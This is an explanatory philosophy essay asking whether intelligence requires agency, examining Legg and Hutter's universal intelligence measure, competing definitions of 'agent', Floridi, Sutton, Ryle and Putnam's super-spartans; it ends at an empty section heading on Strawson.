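# Does intelligence require agency, and does an intelligence without consequences matter?

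## What does it mean to say that intelligence requires agency?

Philosophers of mind and theorists of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether intelligence requires agency, that is, whether a system must act, or at least be able to act, to count as intelligent. Suppose a chess program reads each position and picks a move, which its opponent has to answer. An equally good analyst follows the same games and sees in every position the move the program would choose, but she never touches a piece or says a word, so she wins no games. People disagree about whether that makes her any less intelligent, and about whether an intelligence like hers matters.

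In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They granted that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective, or with no desire to affect its surroundings, but set that possibility aside because such an intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". This passage combines several ideas that a person could accept separately, and it uses "agent" in more than one sense.

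### The basic terms

An agent, in the plainest sense, is a system that receives observations and chooses outputs that can affect what happens next. Its environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a board and an opponent, a game of guessing coin tosses, or the whole world. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on everything that has happened so far. A chess program's policy covers every position that could arise, including the many that never do. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, such as checkmate.

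Authors define "action" differently. Legg and Hutter define it as any signal that an agent sends to its environment. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, define it as an event that changes the state of the environment. Suppose a chess server starts discarding the moves it receives from a program. The program is still acting by Legg and Hutter's definition but not by Luck and d'Inverno's, even though nothing inside it has changed.

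A predictor outputs probabilities for what it will observe and is scored only on their accuracy. Shown half of a chess game between two masters, it might put 70% on a knight move and 20% on a capture, and its score then depends on which move is played. It gains nothing by causing the knight move to be played. The playing program steers, which means it chooses actions to bring about one outcome rather than another.

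### Three senses of "agent"

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) compares ten definitions of "agent" then in use and finds no general agreement. One popular textbook definition, on which an agent is anything that can be viewed as sensing and acting, includes every program, so long as input counts as sensing and output as acting. Franklin and Graesser therefore require that an agent act so as to affect what it senses later. A thermostat meets this requirement because switching on the heating changes the temperature it measures. A payroll program does not, since the payments it prints do not normally change what it reads next, and after one run it sits idle until someone calls it again. Whether something is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is no longer an agent in the dark.

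Franklin and Graesser also require an agent to run over time and have an agenda, but the loop alone gives the minimal sense of the word.

A goal-directed agent is one that pursues something. Luck and d'Inverno define an agent as an object with a goal, which may be somebody else's. A coffee cup on a table is a mere object, but it becomes an agent when it holds coffee for the person who filled it. This is an odd result, because the cup senses nothing and so fails the loop test. It shows that having a goal, on this account, is not just a stricter version of being in a loop.

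Most writers require a goal to help explain behaviour. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, follows Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when attributing one helps to predict, understand or control what it does. Saying that a chess engine is trying to capture the queen helps to predict its moves, whereas saying that a pocket calculator is trying to get the sum right adds nothing to what we already know about it. According to Matuschak's note *Rich Sutton*, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton proposed much the same test in 2016. Dung holds that the patterns of behaviour are objective, even if it takes a certain way of looking to pick them out, so goals do not exist only in the mind of the person making the prediction.

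In the most demanding sense, an agent sets or revises its own goals. Luck and d'Inverno call such an agent autonomous, and say its goals are generated by motivations, which are standing preferences. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank. Their example of a machine that could qualify is a robot that fits tyres to cars but, when its power runs low, drops the tyres and adopts the goal of recharging. Other authors use "autonomous" differently. Dung uses it, in the minimal case, for a system that can start behaving without a prompt. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, uses it for an agent that acts under nobody's mandate, wherever its goals came from.

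With these senses apart, the title question has different answers for a thermostat, a chatbot and a person.

If an agent is anything in a loop with its surroundings, the requirement is easy to meet. The thermostat and the person meet it. So does a chatbot in a long conversation, since each reply shapes what the user types next, though a chatbot that answers one question and then stops seems more like the payroll program. Under this definition, "intelligence requires agency" excludes only systems whose outputs, if any, don't affect what they later take in, such as the silent analyst.

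If an agent must also have a goal, the person clearly qualifies, but the others are harder to classify. The thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees despite draughts and open doors, which fits Dung's description of a system that aims for a state and maintains it under disturbance. But an engineer with the wiring diagram learns nothing more from being told that the thermostat aims for 20 degrees. Experts disagree about the chatbot. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* of September 2025, Sutton denied that language models have goals, arguing that predicting the next word does not change the world. Dung thinks the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to attribute to it the goal of accurate text prediction. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires more of an agent, including a lasting effect on the environment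 and the pursuit of objectives over several steps, and basic chatbots do not meet these requirements. Many current systems do more than basic chatbots. Ferreira describes AI agents that call tools, revise their plans and continue until a task is done. The case for saying these agents have a goal is much stronger, even though most of them still start only in response to an outside request or event.

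If an agent must set its own goals, people may be the only agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) claims that no software agent yet sets its goals without some overall goal from its developers. Chai and Railton are more guarded in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026). They say that humans specify most of the goals, while the systems form sub-goals and carry out plans. People, by contrast, revise their ends as well as their means. Under this strict definition of agency, the thesis that intelligence requires agency comes close to implying that no AI system has ever been intelligent, even if it can prove difficult theorems. Legg and Hutter certainly did not want that implication, since their framework needs a way for someone else to tell the agent its goal.

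### Four claims that "requires" can make

People who agree about what an agent is may still mean different things by "requires".

The conceptual claim is that nothing counts as intelligent unless it is an agent. Sutton holds a version that includes goals. He told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence", and that anything without goals is just a behaving system. Others doubt the claim. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, finds three criteria in use for calling an artificial system intelligent: operating as an agent, using AI methods, and replicating human cognitive abilities. None of them fully satisfies him. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, go further and suggest that intelligence might come from distributed or physical processes that need not be described in terms of agents.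 Part of the dispute is about words, because a stricter definition of "agent" excludes a larger number of capable systems. Ferreira, for example, requires five elements, including intent and feedback, and says that a system lacking any of them is not an agent, however capable it is.

The developmental claim is that nothing becomes intelligent without acting. Chai and Railton argue that in nature agency had to evolve alongside intelligence, because an organism that acts can compare what it expected with what happened and correct itself. They also point to AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, without human-designed input. This is good evidence that acting is a powerful way to learn, but it doesn't show that acting is the only way.

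The measurement claim is that intelligence can be measured only through action and its results. Molina gives a moderate reason for leaning this way, which is that judging a system by its outward behaviour is objective and avoids aspects of the mind that nobody understands well. This makes behaviour convenient to measure, but it doesn't show that intelligence can't be measured in other ways.

The relevance claim is that an intelligence that affects nothing is not worth our concern.

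Someone can quite easily accept either the developmental or the conceptual claim and reject the other. Consider a grandmaster who became strong through thousands of games and can now only follow games in her head. She needed those games, as the developmental claim says, but she doesn't need to keep playing to be intelligent, so one can still reject the conceptual claim. Conversely, when engineers copy a trained chess program onto a new computer, it will play at full strength from its first game. A believer in the conceptual claim can call the copy intelligent, as an agent in working order, and deny that it had to act to become so. A defender of the developmental claim might answer that the original's games belong to the copy's history. That answer isn't available for an engine whose programmers wrote every rule by hand, although one may fairly doubt that such an engine is intelligent at all.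 Legg and Hutter remark that chess can be played mostly by brute-force search.

The measurement claim can also be accepted or rejected on its own. One can think that nobody could ever rate the silent analyst, because a rating requires games, and still think that she is as strong as the program. Someone else might restrict intelligence to agents and yet expect to learn how intelligent a program is by reading its code, before it has done anything. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises a related worry about agency itself. If outward behaviour is the only evidence, it becomes the criterion for agency by default, and mimicry can be mistaken for agency. The paper proposes examining the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

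Relevance is a separate question. A person may find the analyst brilliant and still see no reason to care about her brilliance. Someone who believes that only agents are intelligent may also reject the relevance claim. For example, intelligent beings in a sealed computer simulation could act on one another but change nothing outside it. They would be agents, and one could still think that what happens to them matters.

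Legg and Hutter set idle intelligence aside because nobody could observe it and, "more importantly", because it would have no practical consequence. These stated reasons concern measurement and relevance, and the two leave the conceptual claim open with a "perhaps".

### Capacity, exercise and consequences

A capacity is what a system could do under suitable conditions, whether or not it ever does it. A sleeping grandmaster has the capacity to play chess well but is not exercising it. When people ordinarily talk about intelligence, they mostly mean a capacity, and so do Legg and Hutter when they discuss ordinary intelligence tests. They say it would be a mistake to call a person unintelligent who has a great capacity to learn but knows little for lack of schooling.

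The minimal definition of an agent requires a capacity, since it refers to outputs that *can* affect what happens next. So "the analyst never speaks" leaves open whether she is an agent. She is one if she chooses to keep quiet, but not, even in the minimal sense, if she has no means of producing any output.

It is hard to say what counts as "suitable conditions". Luck and d'Inverno consider a robot with no power supply and count among its present capabilities only those that come from its physical bulk, such as weighing things down. By a more generous standard, the robot can still rivet panels and lacks only electricity. Both standards are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about an analyst with no output, who would play like a champion if she were connected to a board. It is not obvious whether the connection would supply a missing condition, as a battery does for the robot,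 or add a part that she never had. The argument about minds that cannot act depends partly on the answer.

"Without consequences" is similarly ambiguous. It can describe an intelligence that has had no consequences so far, or one that is unable to have any. Sealed moves in chess illustrate the difference. When players used to adjourn a long game, the player to move wrote down the next move and sealed it in an envelope. The move changed nothing on the board overnight, but it could decide the game once the arbiter opened the envelope in the morning. If the envelope had burned unread and the player couldn't say what the move was, it could never have affected the game.

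The idle agents that Legg and Hutter describe seem to have had no consequences yet, but they still could. An agent with no desire to affect its environment today may acquire one tomorrow, and its intelligence is unobservable only while it stays idle. Being unable to have consequences is a much stronger condition. Strictly speaking, no working computer meets it, since every computer draws power and warms the room, so the phrase has to mean that nothing outside the system depends on what the system concludes. A sealed chess program, for example, warms the room equally whether it chooses to move the knight or the bishop. Its choice could still come to matter outside the system if someone attached a screen. What an intelligence might still do is one reason to take an interest in it, but that reason doesn't apply to an intelligence that can have no consequences, so any concern for it needs a different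 basis.

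## Why did Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's success?

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would work for any machine, whatever its senses, speed or hardware. Tests designed for people were unsuitable because a computer could earn a respectable IQ score with a collection of special-purpose programs, such as one for number sequences and another for verbal analogies, and be nearly useless at everything else. So they gathered psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and turned what these had in common into an equation. They make their remark about idle intelligence at the point where they need the agent to have a goal.

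### From expert definitions to a goal

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), a short technical report, contains an earlier version of the 2007 argument. It starts from six expert definitions of intelligence, compared with ten in the 2007 paper. David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests became the standard, defined intelligence as the ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. W. F. Dearborn defined it as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience.

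Legg and Hutter say that in practically all such definitions, an individual interacts with an environment, a problem or a situation. Many of the definitions also speak of success or profit, and success implies a goal. The definitions also emphasize learning and adapting, which would be pointless in a world without surprises, so an intelligent individual must cope with a range of situations. Legg and Hutter therefore define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

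Legg and Hutter objected in 2006 that the intelligence of an agent with no goal would have "no observable consequences". By 2007 they had extended this objection to an agent with no wish to affect its surroundings. They had also split the objection into two parts, and treated the lack of practical consequence as the more important one. In both papers they allow for intelligence "in an abstract sense" but consider only the "concrete kind that interests us".

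The step from interaction to success is less secure than it looks. Legg and Hutter chose the ten definitions for their similar perspective, so some of the agreement comes from the selection. Lewis Terman, who produced the English version of the first modern intelligence test, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, an ability the silent chess analyst has. Legg and Hutter fairly object that this definition only moves the problem, because someone must now define abstract thinking. But even R. E. Snow, whose definition is among their ten, describes intelligence as something internal that "shows through" when a task calls for it, which suggests that it exists before it shows.

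Legg and Hutter also discuss a statement by 52 experts that lists reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience, but does not mention success. They reply that people use these abilities to achieve goals, and that intelligence is the effect of having them. An advantage of this view is that a machine can qualify as intelligent through abilities that no human has. It is less clear whether the analyst qualifies, because "effect" could mean either the ability to succeed, which she may well have, or success itself, which she doesn't.

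V. A. C. Henmon's definition of intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed" raises a similar question. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent, and they require that the knowledge can serve some purpose. A library can't use the knowledge in its books, whereas the analyst could use her knowledge of chess tomorrow if she chose to.

### The equation

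To turn the definition into mathematics, Legg and Hutter need a way to tell an agent what its goal is. Language works for people but not for a cat or a simple program, so they use rewards, as animal trainers do. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. Whoever designs the environment decides what earns the reward, so this one goal can stand for winning at chess or solving a puzzle, just as a dog's interest in treats can be used to teach it many tricks.

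The agent and the environment take turns, and the history is the record of everything they have sent each other so far. Legg and Hutter write the agent as π. It is a policy that takes the history and gives a probability to each possible next action. The environment, μ, does the reverse, and gives a probability to each possible next observation and reward. The universal intelligence of the agent is then

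$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the rewards never add up to more than 1, so $V_\mu^\pi$ lies between 0 and 1. $E$ is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It includes environments that behave randomly, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting how the coin will land.

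$K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long. The agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

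Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A certain fourth-degree polynomial fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be wrong on an IQ test. Giving simple environments more weight favours agents that act on simple explanations.

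Under this measure an agent that acts at random scores low, because it misses even the most obvious patterns. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low. It does superbly in one environment, which takes a fairly long program to describe, and fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have tended to bring reward after which observations. AIXI, Hutter's ideal and uncomputable agent, gets the highest possible score. Nobody can compute any agent's score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The score also depends somewhat on the language used to write the descriptions.

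"Success" in the equation means expected success, so luck does not count. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no then and survive. The intelligent player still made the better choice, given what she knew.

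Measuring expected success over many environments also deals with some of the cases critics raise. Guan's undergraduate thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, describes a student who solves a problem by blindly following a procedure, and a homeowner who gets rich because prices in the neighbourhood happen to rise. Both do well without much intelligence. But the student will do badly as soon as the problem changes, and the homeowner could not have expected to gain, so neither would score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure.

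The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the link between intelligence and good decisions but reject giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious reason to think that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones, and they doubt that people agree about what "simple" means. They think intelligence lies mainly in working out what the realistic possibilities are, which a decision-maker does before comparing actions. She can fail at this by being sure of something without good grounds, or by ignoring good information and treating almost anything as possible. If they are right, much of the work that requires intelligence happens before anyone acts.

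### Two players with the same knowledge

The Two Coins Game, one of Legg and Hutter's examples, shows how a player's score can fail to reflect what the player knows. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. The player wins both coins, worth $1, for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one.

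Now suppose that each coin lands heads 90% of the time. The probability of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, of exactly one head 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and of no heads 0.01. An attentive player will soon notice the bias, because in ten rounds she can expect about eight double heads, and fair coins would produce eight or more only about once in 2,400 such runs.

Two players watch the same tosses and work out the same bias. The first starts guessing two heads and expects to win $0.81 a round. The second keeps guessing one head and expects to win $0.18. Over a hundred rounds, they expect $81 and $18. The second player may not want the money, or she may enjoy working out the bias and not care what happens after that.

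Two players who learn nothing make useful comparisons. The table gives each player's expected winnings per round in dollars, once any learning is over.

| Player | Coins 90% heads | Fair coins | Coins 90% tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the bias and uses it | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Learns the bias, always guesses one head | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Learns nothing, always guesses one head | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
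| Learns nothing, always guesses two heads | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The player who always guesses two heads does as well as the expert when the coins favour heads, but he does worse in the other columns. This is why Legg and Hutter insist on a wide range of environments. The two players who always guess one head get the same score whatever the coins. If they also behave the same way in every other environment, they have the same policy. The equation represents an agent only by its policy, so they count as one agent with one score. It has no term for the fact that only one of them understands the coins.

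One could object that the second player isn't failing at anything. The equation scores her on winning money, whether or not she wants it. Robert Sternberg, another of Legg and Hutter's ten psychologists, defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever *you* want, and a player who only wanted to know the bias has achieved that. Dominitz and Manski would call it unintelligent to knowingly choose an action that does worse by your own standards whatever the facts turn out to be, but decision theory does not question what people want. On their view, guessing one head is a mistake only if she wants the money. Legg and Hutter could answer that they want a common scale for very different machines, not a judgment of her conduct. They can't have that scale if each machine is scored on goals it picks for itself, because a machine with no goals would score perfectly.

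The equation also distinguishes an agent that won't act from one that merely has no occasion to, though both might seem to be cases of idle intelligence. The sum runs over every environment, including those the agent will never meet. An excellent program that nobody ever runs therefore keeps its high score, because its policy covers what it would do if run. The player who always guesses one head scores badly because that is her policy.

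### Look-up tables and the Chinese room

The principle behind the coin game is that inner differences matter only if they affect performance. Two famous thought experiments test this principle with systems that perform well but seem to have nothing intelligent inside.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test, in which human judges exchange typed messages with a computer and try to tell it from a person. The machine contains only a table that lists a suitable answer to everything a judge could type. The table would be far too large to build, but the machine is logically possible, and most people feel that looking up answers is not intelligence. Legg and Hutter admit that a critic could raise the same objection to their measure, or to any measure that considers only outward behaviour. They reply that they do not care, because a machine that can solve a huge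 range of problems in a wide variety of environments has a remarkable ability, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table.

Legg and Hutter's definition must give a lookup table the same score as any machine that behaves identically, because it describes every agent by π, an assignment of action probabilities to histories. Others have tried to exclude the table. According to Legg and Hutter, D. L. Dowe proposed that the Turing test also require the machine to hold a compressed representation of its subject. A table would fail this requirement because it compresses nothing. R. R. Gudwin wanted researchers to examine a system's internal structures and algorithms as well as its behaviour. Either addition could also distinguish the two players who always guess one head, because only one of them has a model of the coins.

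In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for manipulating symbols, and his replies convince the Chinese speakers outside that he knows the language. Searle concludes that a system can seem intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, their measure already accounts for it, because it covers all such situations. If understanding never affects performance, they say, its absence is of no practical concern, and it isn't clear to them how one would define it. They treat consciousness, emotion and free will the same way. Because they aim to build powerful and flexible machines, they consider these things relevant as far as they measurably affect performance, but they don't deny that such things exist.

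The replies are consistent, but they work better for Block's and Searle's systems than for the player who keeps guessing one head. Block and Searle challenge the idea that success is *enough* for intelligence, while the player is a counterexample to the idea that success is *necessary*, and someone could easily accept one idea and reject the other. Against Block and Searle, Legg and Hutter can point to a machine that solves every problem put to it and ask what more anyone could want. They have nothing comparable to point to in the player's case. She plainly understands the coins, but the score leaves that understanding out.

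The second half of the dilemma, that an undetectable understanding would be hard to define, doesn't fit her case well either. Her understanding makes no difference to what she does in the game, but it is easy to define. She knows that each coin lands heads nine times in ten, and she could prove it by changing her policy.

### Can there be agency without intelligence?

Floridi (2023), a philosopher of information, argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that large language models such as ChatGPT process text with extraordinary success but have no intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability. In his view, engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent.

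Part of Floridi's evidence is that the models are brittle. When someone asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, for example, the model gave an answer he called "kindly idiotic". Legg and Hutter could accept this evidence and conclude instead that such a system gets a lower score, because failing at easy questions loses it reward in many simple environments. These errors also come from the models of early 2023, and Floridi expected developers to fix most of them.

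His view doesn't depend on the errors, however. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the announcement of one of his lectures, claims that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. He would presumably say this even of a system that never made a mistake, which Legg and Hutter would call highly intelligent. This disagreement is then close to the one with Searle, and more data about performance won't settle it. As Striano remarks in *Can artificial agents act?*, whether solving problems amounts to intelligence probably depends on the definition one chooses.

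The philosopher Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, disputes Floridi's conclusion on two grounds, one of which is that a language model doesn't produce meaningful text alone. A person writes the prompt and checks and corrects the result, which requires understanding. Van Lier therefore treats the model and its human supervisor as a single collaborative agent that does have intelligence. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, raises a related objection about training. Floridi was impressed that ChatGPT could improve its behaviour without being intelligent, but Carrigan replies that ChatGPT doesn't direct its own improvement, because firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and steer it.

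These replies attribute intelligence to the user and the company, but they don't show that the model has any. Van Lier concedes that the system can generate text without understanding, and she limits her claim to the models of her time. The user contributes much less with AI agents like those Ferreira describes, which can work from one instruction until the task is done. Someone still has to understand the task well enough to set it, but so does an employer who hires an expert.

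Her other argument is stronger. In earlier work with J. W. Sanders, Floridi counted as an agent any system that initiates a transformation in its environment, and they accepted that on this definition a human being does not differ from an earthquake. If an earthquake is an agent, then agency existed without intelligence long before language models, so language models did not separate the two. Van Lier wants to reserve the word "agent" for something that can settle, at least in part, what it does or how it does it. An animal has to eat, for instance, but it can settle when to eat and which way to go to find food. She leaves open whether language models meet this standard. She asks, among other things, whether a model can choose not to respond, a test that the analyst who chooses to keep quiet would pass.

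### McCarthy's definition and Sutton's

Richard Sutton told Patel in 2025 that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. He takes his definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, whose *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. In another interview, published by AIhub, Sutton restates the goal in terms of reward, which brings him very close to Legg and Hutter's position, though he gives no equation. He says that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

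The silent analyst comes closer to counting as intelligent under McCarthy's wording than under Sutton's use of it. Winning a chess game takes some computation, a hand to move the pieces, and a willingness to play. The analyst lacks only the last two, which are not computation. McCarthy also speaks of an *ability* to achieve goals, and one can have an ability without the corresponding goal, as a strong man is able to lift a piano even if he never wants to.

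Sutton adds the premise that without goals a thing merely behaves. His exchange with Patel about language models, part of which appears in Moontower's *What is intelligence?*, makes his reason clearer. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token, or fragment of text. Sutton did not accept this as a goal. He objected that the models have no ground truth, because the next token is what the model should say, not how the world will respond. For Sutton, then, a goal has to concern something outside the system that can turn out well or badly.

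This is a reasonable account of goals, but his earlier view makes it awkward to treat them as the essence of intelligence. Under the test he proposed in 2016, as Matuschak summarizes it, whether a system has a goal depends on whether an observer finds it useful to think of it as having one. The same system could then be intelligent for one observer and not for another. An agent that did nothing would give observers no behaviour to explain, so they would have little reason to ascribe a goal to it, even if it had worked out the bias of every coin in the room. In a more recent interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that anything without goals is not intelligent, unless he means that the models have only one of its components.

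A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* questions the link between goals and intelligence with two examples. Bacteria have goals, since they seek food and avoid hazards, yet hardly anyone would call them intelligent. An intelligent servant, on the other hand, might pursue only someone else's goals. Sutton can accept the bacteria example because he claims only that goals are necessary, and McCarthy can accept the servant example because he never says whose goals they must be. But the servant example does suggest an answer to the idle case, since nobody thinks a servant loses his intelligence when he has no task between orders.

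### A choice of subject

Legg and Hutter claim less than Sutton does. They set aside agents without goals, but they never argue that such an agent would be unable to reason, plan or learn. An engineer has a good reason to do the same, and a translation agency has a similar reason to rank translators by the work they deliver. The agency's ranking would leave out a retired translator who still reads Portuguese all day, but it would be a mistake to infer that she has forgotten the language.

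Their complaint that idle intelligence is unobservable is also hard to reconcile with their view of definitions in general. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it contains no significant pattern. Legg and Hutter defend this definition even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. They point out that if "random" meant "passes our tests", someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They think one should define the concept cleanly and accept that tests have limits, and they take the same attitude to their own measure, which nobody can compute. By that reasoning, an inability to detect idle intelligence might be a limit of our tests and not a flaw in the concept.

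They could reply that the cases differ, because a tester can always improve the estimate by checking a sequence for one more pattern or trying an agent in one more environment. An agent that does nothing gives the tester no evidence for improving the estimate, however long the test goes on. This difference is real as long as behaviour is the only evidence. Someone who agrees with Gudwin that researchers should also study a machine's inner workings could still examine those of an inactive agent.

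So Legg and Hutter's argument depends mostly on practical consequence, which concerns what is worth studying rather than what is intelligent. They come close to separating these two issues when they criticise a test by W. D. Smith, in which a machine answers set problems but does not have to deal with an environment that responds to it. They object that succeeding in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator". That is a good reason to prefer tests in which the agent has to act, but they also take for granted that a spectator can have insight.

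## Can something that never acts be intelligent?

Legg and Hutter allow for an insightful spectator. Logical behaviourists, however, held that statements about the mind are ultimately statements about what people do or would do. On this view, the word "insight" would describe nothing in a spectator that could not act under any circumstances.

### Ryle's case for doing

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the best-known case for understanding intelligence in terms of dispositions in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Kasirzadeh and McGeer follow him in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, holding that being intelligent is nothing more than having a rich array of dispositions. A disposition is a property that something has because of how it would behave under certain conditions. A vase is fragile if it would break when dropped or struck, even if it sits safely on a shelf forever. Likewise,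 to call a woman good at chess is to say how she would play, not to describe something hidden behind her moves.

Ryle argued that a move can be intelligent without intelligent thinking before it. If every intelligent move needed such thinking, that thinking would need earlier intelligent thinking, and so on without end. At some point a person must do something intelligently with no further thinking behind it, so Ryle concluded that intelligence lies in how people do things.

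Kasirzadeh and McGeer explain that he separated the dispositions of objects from the abilities that agents acquire, and that among these abilities he called only skills intelligent, not habits. A chess player's skill takes practice, for example, unlike a vase's fragility.

This account can still allow that the silent chess analyst is intelligent. She could have a skill that she never exercises, just as the vase never breaks. She may even be exercising it now as she works through variations in silence, because Ryle's "behaviour" includes what people do in their heads. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, who complain that critics often overlook this, give the example of doing a sum without writing it down. The argument about endless thinking doesn't rule her out either. It shows that some performances must be intelligent in their own right, and a silent calculation could be one of them. Firmly ruling her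 out would require a stricter view, on which only outward behaviour counts.

### Putnam's super-spartans

Logical behaviourism began as that stricter view. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, traces it to the Vienna positivists of about 1930, who hoped to replace talk of minds with talk of behaviour, as logicians had replaced talk of numbers with talk of sets. Nobody ever carried out the replacement. Over the next thirty years, behaviourism's defenders retreated to the weaker claim that the meaning of a word like "pain" guarantees some connection with behaviour, if only that people in pain normally wince or groan.

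Putnam rejects the weaker claim too, using an analogy with the names of diseases. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms. When they discovered the virus that causes it, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. So "polio" meant whatever normally caused the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. Putnam says pain is likewise whatever normally causes wincing and groaning, and a cause can occur without its usual effects.

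Putnam then imagines a community of "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves never to show pain because they think it important not to. They don't sweat or clench their fists, and they mention their agonies only in calm, pleasant voices. A behaviourist might answer that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born already sharing the adults' beliefs. Finally, he removes the verbal reports. The inhabitants of his "X-world" deny that they have pains and pretend not to know the word. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but nobody could tell this from his behaviour. If the story makes sense, being in pain implies nothing about how someone behaves, or even how he normally behaves.

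A behaviourist would probably reply that nobody could distinguish an X-worlder from a person who really feels nothing, so the supposed difference is meaningless. This resembles Legg and Hutter's complaint that idle intelligence is unobservable. Putnam answers that outward behaviour is not the only evidence. Suppose scientists discover a new kind of wave coming from human brains, find a fairly simple way to decode it into English, and confirm with ordinary people that the decoded sentences match their thoughts. If the same method turns an X-worlder's waves into coherent English about unbearable pain, chance can't explain it, and the obvious explanation is that he is in pain. Astronomers reason the same way when they conclude from the spectral lines of cadmium in sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has ever heated cadmium on the sun.

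Such evidence could mislead. Putnam imagines scientists finding a second kind of wave, which decodes into gloating about how well the first kind has fooled the Earthlings. The scientists would then have to reconsider. But until they find something like that, he says, they need to rule out only the reasonable alternatives, not every ridiculous one somebody might suggest.

This is a strong argument against the behaviourists Putnam describes, and a good reason to reject the idea that intelligence must show in behaviour to be real. It is weaker as an argument about minds that cannot act, because the super-spartans act all the time. They talk and have political opinions, and hiding their pain is itself an action that takes what Putnam calls "a great effort of will".

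The philosopher Stout believes behaviourism may be true, though he knows that most of his colleagues think it obviously false. According to *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, behaviourists have usually made a milder claim, that a person's state of mind affects what he is disposed to do in some way that others could find out. A super-spartan in pain seems to fit this claim, since he would presumably scream if he gave up his ideology. Putnam describes a convert who starts to show pain in the normal way. But the convert reports that his earlier pains were no weaker, and Putnam thinks it absurd that the whole community's claim to feel pain should depend on whether this one man ever lived.

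Pain may be a poor guide to intelligence. Pain is something that happens to a person, whereas intelligence seems much more like an ability, so it is initially more plausible that intelligence consists in being able to do certain things. A behaviourist could accept everything Putnam says about pain and still deny that anything can be intelligent without being able to act.

### Strawson's Weather Watchers

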